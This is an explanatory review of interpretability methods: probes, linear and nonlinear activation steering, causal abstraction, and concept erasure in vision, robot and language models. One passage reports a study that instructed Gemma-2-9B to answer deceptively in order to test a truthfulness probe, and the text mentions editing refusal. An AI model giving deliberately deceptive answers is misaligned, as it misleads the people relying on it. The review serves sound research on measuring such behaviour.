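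Fel and colleagues also applied the method to InceptionV1, an older image classifier with a well-known group of neurons that each detect curved lines at a particular orientation. They found a single block that responded to curves at all orientations. As they turned a curve through a full circle, the block's activation traced a closed loop. Part of that loop repeated every 180 degrees, which explains why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down.

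To test steering, they used SDXL, a diffusion model that generates images from text. They found a block for pretzels, asked the model for a picture of a pretzel, and set the block's coordinates to different values during generation. The replacement has the same form as the edit along a curve:

$$x' = x - z_g D_g + z'_g D_g$$

Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report that different values of $z'_g$ produced pretzels with different shapes. To move around a block more systematically, they fitted a *Kohonen map*, a grid of points that bends to follow the observed activations. Moving across such grids gradually changed the brim and crown of a hat, or the milk pattern and spoon position of a cup of coffee.

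These edits use only sums and linear projections. The nonlinear part is choosing a target among the activations the network produces, which should reduce the risk of an edit that changes only a probe's output. *Structuring Sparsity* argues that the edited activations stay within that region, but its main text supports the steering claims with example images and gives no success rates. The axes of the grid don't correspond to separate concepts, so someone could use it to find a hat with a wide brim, but not to widen the brim while keeping the crown the same.

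### Linear edits in robot models

Robot models are a demanding test of steering because each edited movement changes what the cameras see next, so errors can build up. Some of the most impressive results from linear edits have also come from robot models.

Buurmeijer and colleagues applied the smallest linear edit to $\pi_{0.5}$ as it controlled robots in simulation and in the real world. Their edit adds the same vector $u$ to every token, which they prove is the smallest total change that shifts the average activation, the input to their observer, by $u$. They compared it with rewording the instruction and with "value vectors", an earlier method that overwrites selected activations inside the model. The table shows how often the robot did as intended, in percent:

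| Intended behaviour | No edit | Reworded instruction | Value vectors | Smallest linear edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip a wine bottle at its base (simulated) | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grip a coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

Each simulated figure comes from 100 attempts and each real-world figure from 50. The edit added about 1% to the computing time. It also worked for limiting how high the robot lifted an object, although directly restricting the robot's commands worked well for that too.

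The first two rows show that changing a probe's reading doesn't always change behaviour as intended. The edit always puts the observer's reading inside the target range, by construction, but the robot still gripped the bottle or mug in the wrong place in about a quarter of attempts. The experiments show that linear edits can be useful here, but they included no nonlinear edits, so we don't know whether those would prevent these failures.

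Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared linear methods with nonlinear alternatives on the model OpenVLA-OFT and report that linear probing and steering both remained competitive. Their linear probes predicted how a planned sequence of eight movements would change the position of two mugs. For a given sequence, the prediction is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with weights that depend on the sequence. These probes explained 90 to 98% of the variance in the change, and nonlinear probes added at most 3 percentage points.

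Their steering is linear in a weaker sense than the word suggests. From each state they move the activation along a straight line, but they compute a new direction for every state. Let $z$ be a compressed version of the activation, $s(z)$ a numerical summary of the movements that the model's output network produces from it, and $\lambda$ the probe's weights on that summary in the current state. The steering direction is

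$$d = \left(\frac{\partial s(z)}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \lambda$$

This is the gradient of the predicted outcome, taken through the model's own output network. That network has hidden layers, so the direction depends on the activation. Jeong and colleagues compared it with directions that ignore the output network, using equally large edits. The table gives the median difference in outcome, in millimetres, between steering up and steering down:

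| Quantity to increase | Through the output network | Probe for the change, alone | Probe for the current value | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the robot's hand | +9.8 | +0.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| Height of the white mug | +12.9 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Closeness of the white mug to its plate | +11.9 | +7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of the other mug to its plate | +12.2 | +9.2 | +3.5 | −0.2 |

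The direction through the output network raised the intended quantity steadily in 138 of 140 tests. This edit is much less likely to change only the probe's output, because its direction accounts for how the network turns the activation into movements. The method is easiest to apply at the last layer, where it was tested, because only a small network remains before the movements. The results provide little evidence about earlier layers, and they come from a single task with two mugs.

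### Distance and angle in a robot model

In two of these rows, editing along the probe for the current value lowered both the hand and the mug when it should have raised them. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It examined the shapes that seven concepts form in the activations of MolmoBot, another robot model, and edited two of them.

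One of the edited concepts was the angle of the robot's wrist. A full turn would suggest a circle, but the joint can only turn from about $-173$ to $+173$ degrees, and the activations form an open arc. Its ends lie far apart even though the two wrist positions differ by only 14 degrees in space. No fixed vector can move an activation along this arc, so the researchers trained an autoencoder, with an encoder $E$ that maps activations onto an exact circle and a decoder $D$ that maps them back. From their description, the edit for an angle $\theta$ is

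$$h' = h + D(R_\theta E(h)) - D(E(h))$$

where $R_\theta$ rotates the circle by $\theta$. Taking the difference between two decoded points means that details the autoencoder fails to reproduce stay in the activation.

The edit made the robot move in the opposite direction. For each degree that a single edit added to the wrist angle, the next planned movement turned the wrist back by about a third of a degree. When the edit was applied at every step, the wrist turned the opposite way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edited angle. The researchers conclude that the activations hold the model's estimate of where the wrist is, not a command to move it. If that estimate puts the wrist 20 degrees too far round, the robot will turn it back. If the estimate puts the hand too high, the robot will lower it, which may be what happened in the tests with OpenVLA-OFT.

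The wrist angle is therefore steerable, since editing its value changes behaviour as the new value implies. But to turn the wrist clockwise, a user has to know whether the concept is an estimate or a command. The user can't determine this from the probe's accuracy alone, because a probe can be equally accurate for both.

MolmoBot represents distance to the target object along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for distances under 15 cm and one for 15 to 70 cm. The reading along each direction stays roughly constant outside its range, so the activations form an L. If both readings were exact, the far and near readings would be $(50,15)$ for an object 50 cm away, $(15,10)$ at 10 cm and $(15,5)$ at 5 cm. Changing 50 cm to 5 cm would then take an edit of $(-35,-10)$, while changing 10 cm to 5 cm would take $(0,-5)$. Editing only the near reading in the first case would leave the two readings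 in conflict. The study tested these readings by erasing directions and checking what could still be read. It didn't test edits to the distance, so it's unclear how the robot would respond to them.

The other edited concept, the command to open or close the gripper, comes closest to having a single direction. The researchers found each edit by following gradients from the model's output, rather than using a probe, until the gripper command flipped while the arm's movements stayed the same. One direction accounted for about 70% of the variance among these edits. Moving along that direction alone flipped the command but also changed the arm's movements, and preventing that change required several more directions.

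## Does changing behaviour through a nonlinear map prove that the network uses the concept?

Someone who edits activations through a learned nonlinear map, as Kim did with refusal, can usually make the map more flexible until the edits work. Successful edits are then harder to interpret, because the map itself may perform part of the computation we want to attribute to the network.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

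The usual framework for claims that a network uses a concept is *causal abstraction*. A researcher writes an algorithm with named intermediate variables and matches each variable to part of the network's activations. The network implements the algorithm if interchange interventions on the matched parts change the output as the algorithm predicts.

Each test uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but gives one variable the value it has on the source. The researcher then runs the network on the base but replaces the part of its activation that matches that variable with the same part from the source. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

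The matched part doesn't have to be a set of entries. An invertible *alignment map* $\varphi$ can first convert the activation into new coordinates, $\varphi(h) = (u, r)$, where $u$ stands for the variable and $r$ for everything else. The swap is then

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}(u_{\text{source}},\, r_{\text{base}})$$

Geiger and colleagues' *distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains $\varphi$ by gradient descent so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible. In their version, $\varphi$ only rotates the activation space, so it is linear.

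A nonlinear $\varphi$ can produce a perfect match with an algorithm that the network doesn't run. Network B from the first section receives $(a, b)$, outputs $a$ and ignores $b$. Suppose an algorithm instead computes $v = ab$ and then outputs $vb$. Since $b^2 = 1$, $vb = a$, so the algorithm agrees with the network on every input.

Now let $\varphi(a,b) = (ab, b)$, the map that made the product easy to steer, and match $v$ to the first coordinate. Suppose the base is $(1,-1)$ and the source is $(1,1)$. The algorithm takes $v = 1$ from the source and $b = -1$ from the base, and outputs $-1$. Under $\varphi$, the base has coordinates $(-1,-1)$, the swap makes them $(1,-1)$, and converting back gives the activation $(-1,-1)$. The network then outputs $-1$, matching the algorithm. The outputs match for all 16 pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 100%.

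Network B doesn't compute the product of $a$ and $b$. The map multiplies $a$ by $b$ before the swap and divides by $b$ afterwards, and the network outputs the resulting $a$. A swap along a single direction can't reproduce this effect for all four sources. For a fixed base, the output would depend on whether a weighted sum of the source's $a$ and $b$ exceeds a threshold, which can match their product for at most three of them.

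### A match that always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such matches are nearly always available. If $\varphi$ can be any invertible function at each layer, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
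- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and entries to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one entry per layer left over.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption resembles the one that Pimentel and colleagues used to show that activations keep all the information in the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third assumption can fail when a language model's vocabulary is very large compared with its activations, though they cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice.

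The proof numbers the inputs and constructs $\varphi$ so that the activation for input $k$ has coordinates $(k, k, \dots, k)$. Each coordinate alone then identifies the input. Swapping the first coordinate from input 7 into input 3 gives $(7, 3, \dots, 3)$, which no ordinary input produces. These coordinates still identify both inputs, so they determine what the algorithm would output after the corresponding swap. The proof defines $\varphi^{-1}(7, 3, \dots, 3)$ as some unused activation from which the network gives that output. The third assumption guarantees that there is one. There are only countably many swaps and uncountably many suitable activations, so an unused one is always available.

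After every swap, the network gives the algorithm's answer, because the map in effect looks up that answer and outputs an activation that produces it. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer, so it also covers algorithms with several variables.

### Untrained networks can pass the test

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, and nobody could write down the map used in the proof for a real network. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether ordinary training finds maps that work. Their nonlinear maps were *reversible networks*, whose layers can be run backwards exactly.

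In their first task, a small network receives four vectors and has to output whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. The trained network was right more than 99% of the time. For the algorithm that computes the two equalities separately, linear maps gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, which would suggest that the variables are easiest to find early in the network. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map still reached an IIA above 80% on an untrained network, which can't do the task.

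A related task shows that nonlinear maps can also fail to distinguish two algorithms. "P and Q, or Q and R" is logically the same as "Q, and either P or R", but the two algorithms have different intermediate variables. With linear maps, the second algorithm fitted the later layers of a trained network better, while the IIA of the first fell towards 50%. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly everywhere.

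The experiments on language models used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and "Kristi gave it to" comes next, the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues trained maps at the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a million swaps. With a nonlinear map, the IIA was perfect for untrained models of every size. It was also high, though not perfect, for the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

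In the largest model, an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint during training, including the first, even though the model started to solve the task only at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only as training went on. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task.

On the vector task, the search failed for a third algorithm, which had to copy the first vector into a variable. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, since the trained network gave different activations for all 1.28 million inputs checked. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, the nonlinear map fit them with over 99% accuracy. With the full training set, it could not exceed 55% even on the training data. The map in the proof is therefore far beyond what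 a ten-layer network can learn, but the learnable maps were already strong enough to "find" algorithms in untrained models.

### Can restrictions on the map solve the problem?

One response is to limit the map's complexity, as researchers have done with probes. Results from Pythia give this some support. As the model trains, the map needs fewer layers for a perfect match, so the network must be contributing more of the computation. But this only compares checkpoints and doesn't establish how many layers are acceptable. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled the same question for probes.

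A low limit also has drawbacks. The map $(ab, b)$ is about as simple as a nonlinear map can be, yet researchers who use it would still attribute a product to network B. If they allow only linear maps, the test misses codes that networks use, such as the magnitude code in the smallest GRUs. One compromise is to specify a narrow nonlinear form before looking at the results, as Csordás and colleagues did for the magnitude code.

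The reply based on *generalisation* is that the map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, so one should test maps on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training set. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment for the largest model, using entirely different names in the test sentences. Even complex maps then failed for the untrained model, while for the trained model the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. This test separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, which the IIA on familiar names could not do.

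Testing on new inputs rules out less than this result suggests. In the vector task, the test inputs were new random vectors, and the maps still reached over 80% on untrained networks. Such a test catches a map that has memorised its training inputs, but a map that has learned to compute the algorithm's variable on its own will still generalise. Random labels, used as a control for probes, have the same limitation. In the example with network B, no inputs can be held out, because the swaps already cover all of them.

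Sutter and colleagues recommend relying on assumptions about how the network encodes information, and using linear maps if there is good reason to think that the relevant concepts are linear. Using linear maps makes the test much harder to pass, since they mostly failed on untrained networks. But the conclusion is then only as strong as the assumption that the concepts are linear, and the test can't also serve as evidence for that assumption. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them to favour linear representations here, but that they can't justify this formally. Even their linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the network's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps had also learned some of the task.

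### Linear edits through a pathway that is normally inactive

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) described an "interpretability illusion" in which a linear edit changes the output by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the intended concept.

Suppose that a concept has the value $+1$ or $-1$, and a network's activation is $(x, y, z)$. Both $x$ and $z$ equal the concept's value, and $y$ is 0 on every ordinary input. The network outputs the sign of $z + 2y$, so swapping $x$ alone between two inputs never changes the output.

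Now suppose we swap the component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$. Let the base be $(-1, 0, -1)$ and the source $(1, 0, 1)$. The swap adds $(1, 1, 0)$ to the base, giving $(0, 1, -1)$, and the output changes from negative to positive because $-1 + 2 = 1$. The swap works equally well with the base and source exchanged, so the IIA is perfect. But the edit combines the first entry, which carries the concept but has no effect on the output, with the second, which affects the output but never carries the concept. DAS could easily find this direction, because its training rewards only the change in output.

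The network in this example does use the concept, through $z$, so the mistake is about where and how it does so. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating edits, and that whether they count as illusions depends on one's definition of causality. Part of this is a matter of definition, since the direction $(1,1,0)$ does control the output. But it would be false to claim that the network ordinarily passes the concept along this direction, because $y$ never varies unless someone edits it.

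### Accurate probes with inert directions

Conversely, a linear probe can read a concept very well even though editing along its direction does nothing, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found with task progress in a robot model. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trace one cause to how researchers fit the probe.

*Ridge regression* minimises the squared prediction error, as ordinary least squares does, plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. If one describes the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other, each component gets the weight

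$$w = \frac{\operatorname{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\operatorname{cov}$ is the component's covariance with the concept, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $n$ is the number of examples. Ordinary least squares is the case $\lambda = 0$.

Suppose the concept has variance 1. One component has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the concept, so it explains 25% of the concept's variance. Another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001, so it explains 1%. Least squares gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the component that explains only 1%. Ridge regression with $\lambda/n = 1$ changes the weights to 0.2 and about 0.001. The tiny covariance may be sampling noise or a real correlation that the network doesn't use.

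Emneby and colleagues tested this on two models. One is a small transformer that predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track the probability of each state, which one can calculate exactly. The other is Llama-2-7B, from which they read the birth year of people born between 1900 and 1999. To test a direction in Llama, they swapped its component between two people and compared the decade that the model then predicted with the source person's decade. They chose the ridge penalty that gave the lowest error after such interventions, and used DAS as a reference. Lower is better for both kinds of error:

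| Model and method | Error in reading the concept | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
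| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The most accurate probes were useless for editing. In Llama, the error without any intervention is 13.7. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS within the 100 components that the least-squares probe weighted most heavily, and found no combination of them that affected the output.

The least-squares probe for Llama was easy to fault, because it fitted 4,096 weights to only 8,000 examples. When they trained it on 80% of the data, its error was 0.05 on those examples and 0.38 on the rest, so anyone who tested it on new data would have noticed the overfitting. They don't report how their penalty compares with one chosen for accuracy on new data. The small transformer supports their recommendation better, because its least-squares probe read new sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe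 did, yet the least-squares direction was inert.

The agreement between ridge regression and DAS is useful evidence against the illusion in the last example. Swapping in only values that the source person really has isn't enough to rule it out, though Emneby and colleagues say this limited the risk in Llama. The swap along $(1,1,0)$ also uses only the source's own value, yet it sets $y$ to 1, which never happens naturally. A ridge probe, however, would give $y$ no weight, because $y$ doesn't vary with the concept. Since ridge is fitted without the network's outputs and DAS is fitted only to them, a direction on which both roughly agree is more likely to be one by which the network ordinarily carries the concept. But the agreement is only partial, and even the DAS direction removed only about half of the error in Llama.

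### The features behind a score and the features behind an answer

Two studies instead split a probe's score into smaller parts and test whether those parts also drive the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model 1,600 factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and decomposed its layer 20 activations using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. They ranked these features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe's weights, and once by how much a small change in the feature shifts the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False".

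The rankings had little in common. Of the top 200 features in each, only 22 were the same, though chance would give between two and three. Tiwari and colleagues then removed equally large groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

| Features removed | Main test, 16 features (%) | Five repeats, 23 features (%) | New statements, 28 features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13.0 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
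| High only in the probe's ranking | 6.1 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Removing 54 of the shared features flipped 27% of the answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing the features that ranked high only in the probe's ranking shifted the probe's own score much more (a relative shift of 0.24, against 0.05).

The first group was limited to features to which the output is sensitive, which explains some of the gap between the first two rows. The second group still did far better than random features, and on new statements it flipped more than two thirds as many answers as the first. The probe's ranking also ignores how active a feature is, so a feature that is almost always off can rank highly but rarely contribute to the probe's score. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the top 16 features flipped 17.6% of the answers instead of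 6.1%. Their results show that a probe's weights alone aren't enough to find the features that matter, but they are weaker evidence that the network doesn't use what the probe responds to in practice.

Among 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The removal seems to have taken away some of the support for answering "True", which is a narrower effect than controlling truthfulness, and it did not make the model more honest.

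Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, used *circuit tracing*, which replaces a model's MLPs with sparse features and follows their influence through the network. Tracing normally ends at the score for the next token. Palit and colleagues also traced influence to a linear probe's score, then compared the two sets of features for each prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, removing different groups had these effects:

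| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed (%) | Truthfulness score | Next token changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| Traced only to the probe | 41.3 | 0 | 29.8 | 25 |
| Traced only to the next token | 101.8 | 100 | 41.8 | 100 |
| Traced to both | 36.5 | 38 | 2.9 | 67 |

Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing the output depend on separable mechanisms. For toxicity, the middle two rows fit this well. But the last row counts against a clean separation, because the features traced to both the probe and the output have the largest effect on each probe's score, and removing them often changes the next token too. For truthfulness, these shared features account for nearly all of the score. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features traced only to the truthfulness probe didn't change its score at all, so the separation did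 not appear there.

The next token is also a poor measure of whether a model uses the concept of toxicity. If a neutral report quotes an insult and then says what the platform did about it, the next word may be "removed" regardless of how the model represents the insult. The toxicity might matter only several words later, or when someone asks about it. The table also counts any change of token, but a test of use should count only a particular change, predicted in advance from the concept's new value.

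### What a successful edit supports

A successful edit through any map, linear or not, shows that these changes to the activations affect this behaviour on the inputs tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence from interventions supports claims of this kind, but doesn't show that one has found *the* mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of input. They also recommend stating which explanations the available interventions can't distinguish. For example, swaps through $(ab, b)$ in network B can't distinguish "outputs $a$" from "computes $ab$, then multiplies by $b$".

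The map $(ab, a)$ can distinguish the two networks. It reads the product as accurately as the other map, and its interventions also produce activations that occur in the data, but it changes the product by changing $b$. Network B's output then never changes, and the algorithm's predictions are right only half the time. For network A, which outputs $ab$, both maps give an IIA of 100%. The theorem guarantees that some map will succeed, so one success is weak evidence when the map can be chosen freely. The evidence is stronger if another map that reads the concept equally well gives the same result.

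The strength of the evidence also depends on what the map was trained to do. DAS trains the map to produce the intended outputs, then tests whether it produces them for different pairs of inputs. Li and colleagues trained their nonlinear Othello probe only on the state of the board, so it could not have learned to produce the legal moves that the network predicted after their edits. Their success is much stronger evidence that the network uses the concept than an equally high success rate from a map trained to produce the intended output. It would be stronger still if the same procedure had failed on an untrained copy of the network.

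## What tests would separate a used concept from a merely recoverable one?

Networks A and B from the first section receive the same activation $(a, b)$, but A outputs $ab$ and B outputs $a$. No probe of the activation can tell them apart, but flipping the signs can:

| Edit | Product $ab$ | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip $a$ | changes | changes | changes |
| Flip $b$ | changes | changes | stays the same |
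| Flip both | stays the same | stays the same | changes |

If we set the product only by changing $a$, we would wrongly conclude that B uses it, as with the map $(ab, b)$ in the last section. Flipping $b$ alone, or both $a$ and $b$, would reveal the mistake.

If a network uses a concept, its output should change with the concept, however the concept changes, and stay the same when the concept's parts change but the concept doesn't. In a real network nobody has a complete list of those parts, so researchers need several tests, each of which leaves some question unanswered.

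### Removing the concept

One test is to remove the concept instead of setting it. Removing a concept the network uses should do more damage than removing an equal amount of unrelated information, while removing a merely recoverable concept should not.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this test on BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then deleted the direction it used. For a probe with a weight vector $w$ of length 1, this means

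$$h' = h - \langle w, h\rangle\, w$$

They trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until a linear probe could do hardly better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT then predicted a hidden word correctly, in percent:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | BERT, nothing removed | BERT, random directions removed | BERT, property removed |
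|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 820 | 71.2 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 78.3 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 84.4 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 95 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The 12-tag version of part of speech clearly passes the test. Phrase boundaries are almost as easy to read, but removing them does little damage. When the word was visible to BERT instead of hidden, removing phrase boundaries raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The row for grammatical relations is uninformative, because BERT's activations have only 768 entries and both removals left essentially nothing.

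Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance. They tested only six properties, so they were unlikely to detect any but a very strong correlation. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a property can be readable but matter little.

The kind of damage is more informative than the amount, because BERT's errors are those one would expect from a model that had lost information about parts of speech. Removing the 12 tags cut BERT's accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced words like "and" and "of" with words like "rotate" and "say". Among 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards.

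Removing a concept can also delete information that merely correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output step. With the 12 tags, accuracy at predicting hidden words rose to 66.5%, higher than before the removal. But a hidden word's correct tag is a large hint that BERT did not originally have, so the higher accuracy could hide a loss of other information. A fairer comparison would give the same hint to a copy of BERT with nothing removed.

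### Removal from a nonlinear code

The procedure of Elazar and colleagues removes nothing from the activation $(a, b)$, because the best-fitting linear probe for $ab$ has zero weights and so gives no direction to delete. Network A keeps working, which a careless researcher could mistake for evidence that it doesn't use the product. Elazar and colleagues warn that they remove only linear information, and they call for nonlinear methods.

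Setting $b$ to 0 removes all information about the product $ab$, because $a$ alone is $+1$ equally often whether the product is $+1$ or $-1$. Setting $a$ to 0 also removes all of it. Network B is unaffected by the first deletion but useless after the second, so even a perfect removal can make it look as if B uses $ab$.

Checking that a concept has been completely removed is also harder when it is encoded nonlinearly. Even if a few larger probes fail on the edited activations, another probe might succeed. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder that turns an activation into a code $z$, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from $z$ and the concept's value $t$. They prove, under stated assumptions, that if the rebuilding is perfect and $z$ is statistically independent of $t$, no probe can recover the concept after the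 removal. Researchers can also set the concept by changing $t$ before decoding.

This guarantee covers completeness, but it doesn't determine which variables the edit changes. For $t = ab$, both $z = a$ and $z = b$ meet the conditions. Changing $t$ flips $b$ in the first case and $a$ in the second, so the method can lead to opposite conclusions about network B, just as the maps $(ab, a)$ and $(ab, b)$ did.

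Nonlinear removal tends to remove more of the activation along with the concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects activations onto fewer dimensions, and finds that the concept becomes steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions remain. The control then has to remove the same number of dimensions. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) tries to limit the damage by keeping edited activations close to those of natural inputs, and reports the best results so far on nonlinear removal. This makes an edit less likely to break the network in an unrelated way, but it doesn't determine whether to change $a$ or $b$.

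### When removing or editing has no effect

A network can use a concept and still behave the same after the concept is removed from one layer, because later layers may restore it. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. A removal test should therefore include new probes on later layers as well as on the edited one. If the concept comes back, the test can't show whether the network uses it.

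*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports that a probe could best read a language model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise at layer 8, but that an edit adding a difference in activations there had no effect on the output. Adding the same difference in the second half of the network, starting at around layer 36, had most of the expected effect. This is a good reason to test edits at many layers, not just where the probe does best. It is weaker evidence that the network ignores the information at layer 8, because the later layers must get the partner's expertise from somewhere and may have got it from other copies that the edit missed.

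The result of a test also depends on which behaviour is measured. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating a high-level and a low-level state. Removing the high-level state at every step hardly changed the share of correct output tokens, but the share of valid paths fell by 32.5%. Measuring only the tokens would have made the state look unimportant. In the same networks, linear probes could read many properties of the puzzles, but the directions they used had no special influence on the output.

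Another test is to probe the model on inputs it gets wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the last layer still found the right answer in 74% of them. On those inputs, the layer evidently contained the information, but it didn't determine the output. The model may still use that information on inputs it gets right.

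### Holding other concepts fixed

Flipping $b$ while keeping $a$ fixed changes a concept without changing something correlated with it. In a language model, researchers can do this by choosing pairs of inputs on which two candidate concepts predict different outputs.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around such pairs. In its multiple-choice task, the base question might have options labelled A, B, C and D, with the fourth, D, correct. The source question might have options labelled Q, X, M and T, with the second, X, correct. If an interchange intervention transfers the position of the correct answer, the model should answer "B", the second label in the base question. If it transfers the label itself, the model should answer "X". An edit that transfers a mixture of the two can't pass both tests.

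Another task tests the hypothesis that models add two-digit numbers by carrying a one, as people do on paper. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If the hypothesis is right, copying the model's representation of "no carry" from the second sum into the first should make it answer 32 instead of 42. With DAS, the linear method from the last section, this worked in 65% of cases in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B at the best layer for each model.

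A low score like this could mean either that DAS missed the carry or that the models add in some other way. Mueller and colleagues designed the benchmark to compare methods, so they have to assume that the hypothesised variable is in the model. A researcher who wants to know whether it is there would instead have to assume that the method can find it.

Pairs of inputs can separate only concepts that someone has thought of. If position and label both correlated with a third concept that nobody varied, researchers could attribute the result to the wrong concept.

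### Graded edits

If the concept comes in degrees, the size of an edit's effect can help show whether the network uses it. Suppose a robot slows down as it approaches a cup, moving at 10 cm per second when the cup is 50 cm away, at 6 when it is 30 cm away and at 2 when it is 10 cm away. If its network uses distance, editing the represented distance from 50 cm to 30 cm should slow the robot to about 6 cm per second, and editing it to 10 cm should slow the robot to about 2.

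A smooth effect is not enough by itself. Editing how large the cup looks might also slow the robot, and a stronger edit would probably slow it more. The better comparison is between the edited run and a real input that has the intended value. Bhardwaj and colleagues define this as the *steerability risk*:

$$R_S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(\tilde\pi_k,\ \pi_k^{*})$$

Here $\tilde\pi_k$ is the network's distribution of actions after the edit on input $k$, $\pi_k^*$ is its distribution on a real input where the concept has the new value, and $d$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. If the network uses the concept, the risk should be low at every size of edit. Editing an unused concept should leave the network's actions unchanged.

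They also suggest an easier test, called *strong decodability*, to run before trying an edit. The researcher changes the input so that the concept's value changes, then checks whether the same probe reads the new value correctly without retraining. For example, suppose a probe is meant to read the height of the object named in an instruction, but every instruction in its training data named a red mug. The probe might read the mug's height instead. Changing the instruction to ask for a blue bowl would reveal this.

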